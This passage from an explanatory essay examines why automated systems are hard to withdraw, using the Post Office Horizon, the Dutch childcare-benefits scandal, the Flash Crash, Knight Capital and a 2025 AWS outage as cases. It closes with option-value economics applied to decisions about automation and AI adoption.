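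The presumption that computer evidence is reliable has itself become hard to withdraw. Computer records now appear in many prosecutions, including routine driving cases, and the UK government warned that the 1984 wording could today cover everything from bank software to text messages. The government asked for views on reform in early 2025. A year later, the legal charity JUSTICE, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords still complained about "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

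### Four attempts to leave

In May 1999, before the Post Office signed the Horizon contract, the Treasury warned the prime minister that the supplier would not grant permanent licences for all the software. It said that whoever owned the rights could "drive a costly settlement with the Post Office". The government went ahead after an independent panel judged the project viable.

The Post Office has wanted to change supplier since 2012. It hired IBM and others to build a replacement, and work began in 2013. The project failed in 2015, according to Computer Weekly, or 2016, according to the BBC, at a cost of £40 million. The Post Office then paid Fujitsu £107 million for at least four more years. A procurement specialist told the BBC that the lack of rights to the code had probably contributed to the failure, because IBM would have had to start from scratch.

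The Post Office next planned to move Horizon to Amazon's data centres. It abandoned this plan and paid Fujitsu more than £95 million for a two-year extension, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. It also had to refurbish the data centres it had hoped to leave, which The Stack estimated would cost £36 million.

Meanwhile the Post Office was building its own replacement system, New Branch IT (NBIT). According to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*, it was due by March 2024 for £200 million, but cost estimates later rose to as much as £2 billion. The Post Office ended the project in 2025 and looked for outside suppliers instead, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

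The fourth attempt to replace Horizon separates running the existing system from building the new one. Accenture will take over the first task from Fujitsu while working on the second with OneView Commerce, a retail software company. Horton (2026) gives the contract values as £269 million and £141 million. The Post Office signed the last of its main suppliers in August 2026, but its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* gives no date for the new system to reach branches. Branches still use Horizon, 27 years after its introduction.

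The Post Office has extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2027, and its *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) says another six to twelve months may be necessary. The notice describes Horizon as five systems in one, covering banking, financial services, government services, mail and retail, all written in outdated versions of programming languages. A quick change of supplier would disrupt services, risk losing know-how and mean paying for two systems at once. The Post Office had reason to stress these difficulties, since procurement law let it extend the contract without competition only if changing supplier was impractical. But its failed attempts to replace Horizon suggest the difficulties are real. A minister told the House of Lords in 2025 that removing Fujitsu immediately would mean closing every local post office.

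The latest extension brings the contract's total value to £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original £846.7 million. Not all of this is the cost of failing to leave, because post offices would have needed some computer system anyway. The BBC's figure of more than £600 million for extensions since the Post Office began looking for another supplier is a closer estimate of that cost, though that money also paid for a working service. These figures exclude redress, which Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, put at more than £1.7 billion in October, with 87% of claims settled. The government gave wrongly prosecuted postmasters until the following summer to apply.

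The Post Office stopped its Horizon prosecutions, the worst use of the system, in 2015, long before it could replace the system itself. Subpostmasters still have trouble with it. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 of them for the public inquiry, seven in ten reported an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020.

### The cost of repair in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the government found it much easier to stop using the software than to repair the harm. The tax administration paid parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaimed it if they turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with high scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

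Officials used the model to choose whom to examine, but most of the damage came from a policy that people had made. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, officials often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

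The tax administration had dropped the model by then. In 2020 the government set aside about €500 million for compensation, but later estimates of the cost exceeded €5 billion. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and it has recognised more than 40,000.

Payments of €30,000 to each of 40,000 parents come to €1.2 billion, which is less than half of the total cost. The Dutch government also cancelled or paid off many of the parents' debts, compensated their children and set up procedures for people with greater losses. Officials had to reconstruct old files to decide who qualified, and many parents waited years for an answer. Australia avoided such inquiries by giving blanket refunds for Robodebt.

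Payment cannot fully undo the effects of such a debt. Some families had lost their homes, jobs or marriages in the meantime. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,000 children of affected parents in care, although the figures alone do not show that the debts caused the placements.

### Systems that institutions did withdraw

Cases like these could suggest that institutions hardly ever give up an automated system, but many have. Redden and colleagues found 61 that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They also recorded the factors behind each decision, and one system can have several:

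| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

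Doubts about whether the software worked were the most common factor in decisions to withdraw it, which is encouraging because it means agencies sometimes act on poor results. Public opposition can also work quickly. Boston school officials used an algorithm to make bus times fairer across the city, but they had not consulted parents, and they dropped the new timetable after protests.

Only 31 of the 61 systems were in use when the authorities stopped them. Another nine were in pilot and three were still in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, and they are weak evidence of how hard it is to withdraw a system that an institution depends on. Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. The sample includes Robodebt and Michigan's fraud program, which show that a cancellation can come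 years late. Michigan switched its program off, and its legislature also passed a law in 2017 requiring that people make fraud determinations.

The sample cannot show how often governments withdraw automated systems, because few kept a register of the systems they used and nobody knows the total. Redden and colleagues found their 61 cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching public sources. This method would miss software that an agency retired quietly, and it probably exaggerates the role of journalists, because cases that reach the news are easier to find. The study also did not measure what each withdrawal cost.

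Private employers have reversed course as well. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system to answer calls. The staff's union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs were not redundant and offered to let the workers keep them.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But Klarna kept the assistant and still gave it a large share of the work. Restoring some human service in this way is much easier than withdrawing the software. Both companies also drew on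 a large supply of people who knew how to answer customers' questions, and an agency that needs experts in its own benefit rules may not find them so easily.

### Cheap and expensive exits

How long a system has run is a poor guide to how hard it is to withdraw. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested crime-forecasting software for four years, asked outside experts to review it and then decided against it. Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted about as long but left a mass of debts to refund. The German trial left no such debts, and the police could patrol without forecasts.

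Software is easy to stop if the service can continue without it. The Commonwealth Bank still had its 45 workers, and Veterans Affairs still has staff who decide survivors' claims. Robodebt was also easy to stop, because nobody needed the debt notices it produced. But post offices cannot serve customers without a system like Horizon, and few people who now work behind a counter have ever kept the accounts on paper.

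How hard it is to repair the harm from an automated process depends largely on what people did with its output. An inaccurate forecast needs no repair if nobody acted on it, but someone wrongly told they owe a debt may lose their home and then spend years arguing about compensation. Good records and a single rule for refunds make repair easier, but they cannot make up for a long delay. Early warnings therefore matter most in systems that take money from people or accuse them of something, even if those systems would be easy to switch off.

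An institution can make a later exit cheaper when it buys the software, because suppliers still want the contract and it can insist on rights to the code, a usable copy of its data and help with the handover. The Post Office began adding such terms late. A 2021 notice describes a new process for access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, more than 20 years after the original deal. In 2023 the Post Office bought a licence to Horizon software for £10 million, far less than it had paid for extensions. By then it also needed Fujitsu's staff to explain how the system worked, and the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* includes the transfer of "key people" to Accenture.

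## Failures that sustain themselves in automated infrastructure

The Post Office has had 14 years to plan its exit from Horizon, but people who run a stock exchange or a data centre may have only seconds to stop a failure, because much of their software reacts to other software. A program that sells shares responds to prices set by other programs, which then respond to its sales. This loop can run thousands of times before anyone reads the first warning.

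The sociologist Charles Perrow described the conditions for this kind of failure in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack to absorb it. An office with paper files is loosely coupled, because a claim can wait on a desk for a day while somebody makes a phone call. Perrow argued that a system with both properties inevitably has accidents, because its operators don't have enough time to understand an unfamiliar problem.

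*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in computer systems. Each part may recover well from a shock on its own, but its recovery can disturb the other parts, whose own recovery then disturbs it again.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) to describe a pattern they had seen in large computer systems.

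Suppose a website receives 3,000 requests a second. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of them, and the other 300 go to a database that can handle 400 a second. The website copies each database answer into the cache, but if an answer takes more than one second, the website stops waiting and copies nothing.

Now a fault empties the cache. All 3,000 requests a second go to the database, and its queue grows by 2,600 a second. After about 0.15 seconds the queue contains 400 requests, a full second's work, so every later request will time out. The database keeps working at full capacity, but it is answering requests that have already timed out, so the cache stays empty. Repairing the original fault does not end the overload, which gets worse if the website repeats each failed request.

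To recover, the operators have to cut demand below 400 requests a second, about 13% of the normal level. Halving it would not help, because 1,500 requests a second would still reach the database. They also have to clear the queue, which after one minute holds 156,000 requests, enough to occupy the database for six and a half minutes. Answers then arrive in time, the cache begins to refill, and the operators can gradually let users back in. If the cache answers a share h of requests, the service can handle 400/(1 − h) a second, which is 800 at 50%, 2,000 at 80%, and the full 3,000 only at about 87%.

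Brooker (2021), an engineer, describes the full cache and the empty cache as two stable loops, and the system can stay in either one until something changes. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, reproduced the problem with a real database and cache. When demand was low, their system recovered even after they wiped the whole cache. At higher demand, losing part of the cache could leave it stuck, and they counted a run as a failure if it had not recovered after an hour.

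Operators accept this risk because the cache saves so much money. Without it, the database in the example would need seven and a half times its present capacity, and nearly all of that capacity would be idle on an ordinary day.

Operators also find it hard to know how large a shock a system can withstand. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues cut the processing power of a database's main server by 78% for ten seconds, and the service recovered by itself. It did not recover from an 80% cut of the same length, but it did when the 80% cut lasted nine seconds or when they reduced demand by about 30% beforehand. An operator who had tested only the 78% cut would have had little reason to expect a collapse at 80%.

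Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade to such failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures they studied. Brooker thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated how new the idea was, because control engineers and people in health care had long known of similar problems. That criticism is probably fair, but it makes it more worrying that these outages persist.

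### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down over 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets, published their staffs' account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., when buyers were already scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about US$4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, in which the company placed some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

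Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the first contracts the company's program sold and soon began to resell them. This added to the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even if the extra volume is the same contracts changing hands. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by 1.7% in roughly the same 15 seconds. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

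At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), of the exchange's owner, CME Group, testified that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place until an auction had set a new price. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The pause had stopped the fall, but the mutual fund company's program, whose sale had set it off, kept selling until about 2:51.

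Pauses helped less in the stock market, because each firm paused separately. Many had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp fall so that staff could check for errors. When many withdrew at once, the only buy orders left for some shares were placeholders at absurd prices. More than two minutes after E-Mini trading had resumed, Accenture's shares sold for one cent, according to CME Group. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them, but orders went to exchanges that had not.

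The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Few automated failures are so easy to repair. But firms had held back from trading partly because they feared such cancellations, which could undo one half of a matched pair of trades and leave them exposed on the other.

Researchers have disputed the official explanation. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders had traded much as they had on the previous three days. Those traders and the other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund company's program never placed orders designed to trade immediately, but another study found that half its orders were. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents'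 home in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

Several of these explanations may be right, since a market with few buyers is vulnerable to any large seller. Perrow's point about complexity seems to apply, because experts still disagreed years later even though investigators had a record of every E-Mini trade.

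### When removing the new code made things worse

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than US$460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its software. An attempt to undo the latest change spread the fault, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The software was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but it left the code on its servers. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved this counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

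In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. Knight intended the code to replace an old trading function called Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Orders with the flag activated Power Peg on that server, and it kept trading because it no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

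Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code, which was not at fault, from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders with the flag were still arriving, and they now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old software had been safe in July only because Knight was not using the flag then.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trades whichever code was running, but the SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do this. Senior staff saw a huge position building, but the monitoring program could not block orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

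Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time, beginning on 27 July. This gave it little protection, because the exchange's programme had not yet started, so the early servers had presumably handled no orders with the flag.

Knight's failure was not metastable, because the faulty code remained active throughout. But it shows how expensive a delay can be in a tightly coupled system, since Knight lost about US$10 million for every minute of trading. It paid much less than it lost, US$12 million, to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

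### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

A program called the Planner regularly lists the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, publish these lists in the DNS, the directory that computers use to find one another. AWS runs three copies so that if one fails, the others can keep publishing.

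Shortly before midnight on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked that its list was newer than the published one, but another Enactor then published a much newer list. The late Enactor overwrote the newer list with its old one. The other Enactor's routine clean-up then deleted the old list as out of date, which removed DynamoDB's addresses from the directory. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. The failure was caused by the combination of three sensible precautions, namely the check, the clean-up and the spare copies.

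Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach DynamoDB again within 15 minutes. But the system that manages Amazon's physical servers did not recover. It must regularly renew a lease on each server, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. When it tried to replace them all, there were so many that its attempts timed out and were added to the queue again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after DynamoDB had returned.

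AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming requests at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the machines that managed the leases, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 they had restored every lease.

The resulting backlog delayed the network settings for new servers. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, began using some of these servers before their settings arrived. The servers alternately failed and passed their health checks, which overloaded the checking system and led an automatic safeguard to take working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the safeguard at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. The outage continued for nearly 12 hours after they restored DynamoDB's addresses.

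### Ways to break the loop

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when it passes a set limit. Load shedding means turning away some demand so that a system can handle the rest. Under manual control, people switch off an automated action or do the work themselves.

| Method | What it interrupts | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | All trades or requests, usually for a short time | Nobody gets service, and activity may move elsewhere | The five-second pause in E-Mini trading |
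| Load shedding | Some of the incoming demand | Some users get no service | Amazon's limits on requests |
| Manual control | A particular automated action | It takes time and needs people who understand the system | Amazon's engineers switching off the safeguard |

Circuit breakers can act as fast as the software they interrupt, but somebody has to set the limit in advance. If the limit is too low, they will stop a service that would have recovered by itself. In a connected market, they also need to cover every exchange. CME Group (2010) asked regulators to require similar pauses across markets, and the SEC introduced circuit breakers for all stocks in the S&P 500 after the crash.

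Operators used load shedding in over 55% of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, but it can fail if the system has also lost capacity. During a test at Twitter, a long queue of requests used up memory, and freeing memory slowed the processing of requests, which made the queue longer. Operators cut demand to its pre-test level, but the service did not recover until they restarted it.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues think load shedding, or turning requests away, is often the wrong remedy. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30, with unanswered requests repeated every four steps. A long enough surge left it with a backlog that kept growing after demand returned to normal. Waiting longer before each repeat would prevent this, though some users would wait longer. Serving new requests before repeated ones could prevent it without that delay.

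Manual control is the most flexible method, but people may not be able to keep up. During the Flash Crash, some firms went back to trading by hand and had to limit themselves to a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Operators who seldom practise will also be slower. Amazon's engineers solved their problem, but customers had to wait hours while the engineers worked out how.

### Is automated infrastructure less safe?

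Despite these failures, exchanges and data centres would probably be less reliable if people took back control. No person could have reacted to the half-second fall that triggered the E-Mini pause, so the safeguard that worked best that day had to be automatic. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of directory records, which software updates whenever machines fail or AWS adds capacity. A staff of any realistic size doing this by hand would presumably make more mistakes and take longer to fix them.

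James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that by most measures the automated market network was "working better than ever before". His examples were mostly about speed, cost and trading volume, so they are better evidence that automation improves ordinary service than that it prevents disasters.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. Public reports cannot show whether automation makes outages more or less common overall, because companies explain their major failures but seldom list the faults their software repaired unnoticed.

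Automation may make a service's worst outage longer even if it reduces total downtime. Suppose a service run by hand fails 50 times a year for 20 minutes each time, and an automated one fails once a year for fourteen and a half hours. The automated service is down for 870 minutes a year instead of 1,000. Most shops could manage without card payments for 20 minutes, but many would lose a whole day's sales in the longer outage. A hospital might be able to switch to paper for either length of outage, provided its staff had practised.

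Engineers are getting better at finding these weaknesses in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues offer a way to prove that a design will recover from specified kinds of shock, though they call it a modest first step. AWS already tests how much work its systems can handle and is building tests of how its server-management system recovers.

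## Calculating the value of being able to reverse

Reserve staff, rights to a supplier's code and tests of how a system recovers make automation easier to reverse, but they cost money. To decide how much to spend on them, an institution needs some idea of what the ability to reverse is worth. Economists found a way to calculate this in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land.

Suppose a benefits agency is deciding whether to automate all its claims. The system will bring a gain of £2 million in the first period. After that, the agency estimates a 70% chance that the system will prove good, with a further gain of £10 million, and a 30% chance that it will prove bad, with a loss of £15 million. The figures are invented, and the amounts include gains and losses to claimants. For simplicity, a pound later counts as much as a pound now.

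### Option value

If the agency can never go back, automating is worth 2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 4.5. This is above zero, so automating would pass a simple cost-benefit analysis.

But perhaps the agency could wait one period and find out whether the system is good, for example by watching another agency use it. It would lose the early gain of 2 but would automate only if the system was good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7.

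*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about developing land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied it to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often, even if the planners don't mind risk.

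Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between two ways of deciding. If A and N are the later payoffs from automating and not automating, then

option value = E[max(A, N)] − max(E[A], E[N])

In the first term, the agency learns the truth and then picks the better course, which is worth 7. In the second, it picks whichever course is better on average, which is worth 2.5 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15). The option value is the difference, 4.5, which matches the value of irreversible automation only by coincidence. The option value can never be negative, because an agency that learns the truth is free to ignore it.

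The option value is also the largest early gain worth giving up to wait. If the first period brought a gain of 5 instead of 2, irreversible automation would be worth 7.5 and the agency should go ahead. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes a passage in which Arrow and Fisher accept that an irreversible project may still be worth doing, because irreversibility only lowers the benefits that planners weigh against the costs.

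An agency that wrongly assumes it can withdraw a bad system at no cost will value automation at 2 + 7, or 9. That is twice what irreversible automation is worth, and any business case that leaves out the cost of withdrawal contains the same error.

### When only use reveals the truth

Waiting is worth 7 only if the agency will learn the truth without using the system. If it has to use the system to learn, it will know no more after waiting than before. It will then automate because the average is positive, and waiting is worth 2.5. Automating now would be better, even irreversibly, because it also brings the early gain.

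Fisher and Hanemann call these two cases independent and dependent learning. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for decisions about nature.

The agency could also run a pilot that irreversibly automates a tenth of its claims and reveals whether the system is good. It would gain 0.2 at first, then gain another 10 if the system is good or lose 1.5 if it is bad. The pilot is worth 0.2 + 7 − 0.45, or 6.75.

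That figure depends on the pilot being large enough to expose a bad system. If the chance of exposing one equals the share of claims automated, a pilot covering a tenth of claims will miss a bad system nine times out of ten, and the agency will then automate everything. The pilot's value falls to 3.1, which is less than the value of automating everything at once. The best share to automate first would be about 72%, and doing so would be worth 4.85.

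### Paying to go back

Now suppose the agency automates everything but can undo it for 5 if the system proves bad. This choice is worth 2 + 7 − 0.3 × 5, or 7.5, the most of any so far.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Automate everything irreversibly | 2 + 7 − 0.3 × 15 | 4.5 |
| Wait, and learn the truth anyway | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
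| Automate a tenth irreversibly, and learn the truth | 0.2 + 7 − 0.3 × 1.5 | 6.75 |
| Automate everything, with reversal for 5 | 2 + 7 − 0.3 × 5 | 7.5 |

If reversal costs c, full automation is worth 9 − 0.3c. Waiting is worth 7 if it will reveal the truth, so in that case the agency should wait when c is above about 6.7. If the agency can learn the truth only by using the system, the alternative is the pilot, which is better when c is above 7.5.

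The cost of reversal usually grows as staff, contracts and connected programs adjust to the system. Say it starts at 5 and rises by 20% for every year that passes before the agency discovers that the system is bad:

| Years before discovery | Cost of reversal | Value of automating everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.20 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.84 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.52 |

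If the agency takes more than about 19 months to discover that the system is bad, waiting would have been better. After just over six years, reversal costs more than the loss of 15 it would prevent, so the agency would keep a system it knew to be bad. Such delays are realistic, since Veterans Affairs left a reported defect in its software for about five years.

Only the cost of reversal varies in this table. In practice, a bad system also does more harm the later the agency discovers the problem, and an agency that waits longer to learn whether a system works goes longer without its benefits if it does.

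### Two models of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may at some point cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. An industry should switch once

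αQ_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the industry gains now from switching. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the industry. The right side is the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster (μλ) times the chance that the industry is stuck (η) times what a stuck industry would lose. That loss is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output. The g's are growth rates and ρ is the discount rate.

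In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening, and if it is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Half of the industries that had switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60. Adoption should be slower when the new technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it.

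The equation also implies that the first industries should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. Part of this delay comes from assuming that the two technologies start out equally good, so nobody gains from switching on the first day. The figures of 40 and 60 years are better read as an illustration than as advice.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If early use reveals the harm and society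 can then withdraw, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%. Between those two thresholds, society would accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful.

Gans compares the best level of early adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

| | Society can withdraw | Society cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only through use | Adopt more | Adopt less if optimistic, and often more if pessimistic |
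| People learn without use | No change | Adopt less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they acknowledge that early adoption might help. Gans replies that laboratory tests can find a technology's direct effects but may miss the ways people change their behaviour once it is in use. He also favours caution, however, and in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) he recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

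Automated decision systems fit both models in part. Officials could have found Robodebt's averaging error before the launch, but distorted data and deskilling appear only once an institution uses a system. These effects also take time to develop, and an institution that automated twice as many claims would not learn any sooner how ten years of reliance on the system affects caseworkers.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, including learning about side effects that appear only after some time. They propose a limit on how far a firm may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that such a limit gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how much risk it wants to take. The model treats every expansion as irreversible, so its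 limits are probably too strict for systems that an agency can withdraw. The regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

### Collingridge's advice

Often nobody can supply such an estimate, or even list the possible outcomes. Collingridge called this ignorance. He advised people facing it to put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping the ability to change it. He also advised them to prefer choices whose errors they can find quickly and correct cheaply.

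Suppose a bad system would lose the agency 100, not 15, because of an unforeseen effect. Irreversible automation could then leave the agency 98 worse off. If the agency can still reverse for 5 and discovers the problem in time, it ends up only 3 worse off, however large the unforeseen loss would have been. The advice protects against effects that nobody could have included in the calculation, but only if the agency notices them before they do much damage.

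Finding errors sooner is also valuable. In the table of rising reversal costs, discovering a bad system after one year instead of four raises the value of automation from 5.89 to 7.20, so the agency could spend up to 1.3 on monitoring that achieved this.

An agency does not always need a precise probability. With a reversal cost of 5, automating everything is better than waiting to learn whether the system is bad, as long as the chance that it is bad is below 40%. If the agency cannot reverse, that chance has to be below about 13%. Officials who know only that the risk is between 20% and 35% can still conclude that they should automate only if they can reverse.

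### Objections

Delay can harm people now. A family that waits months for a caseworker's decision may lose its home, and a better system next year will not restore it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes the same problem in climate policy, where governments that wait may avoid wasting money they cannot recover but allow warming they cannot undo. It adds that delay brings no benefit if nobody will learn anything from it. Both points are right, so the harm of waiting should be counted in full. The agency should add it to the early gain from automating and go ahead, even irreversibly, if the total is above 4.5. A pilot or a reversible system can help some of these families without committing the agency permanently.

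Another objection is that human systems are also hard to change. Prejudices like those of the Dutch student-grant officials can persist, and an agency that keeps its caseworkers also commits itself to salaries, routines and old mistakes. But it can usually automate later, while an agency that has lost its caseworkers may need a decade to replace them. The objection is stronger when waiting also removes an option. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can mean missing an opportunity, as it might if a supplier is about to stop supporting the agency's old computers.

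Flexibility also costs money. Croy criticised Collingridge's advice because people who want to correct errors easily have to pay for monitoring, for the errors and for the time that correction takes. How much the agency should pay for flexibility depends on its alternatives. Being able to reverse at a cost of 5 raises the value of full automation from 4.5 to 7.5, so this ability is worth 3 to an agency that must automate everything now. The ability is worth only 0.75 if the agency could run the pilot instead, and 0.5 if waiting would reveal the truth. A large reserve of trained staff might well cost more than that.

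Pilots also have costs, which the example leaves out. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), a venture investor, uses a model to compare piloting with waiting and finds that a pilot is better only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Modular systems also have an advantage in the model because a firm can replace their parts separately, which lets early adopters benefit from later improvements.

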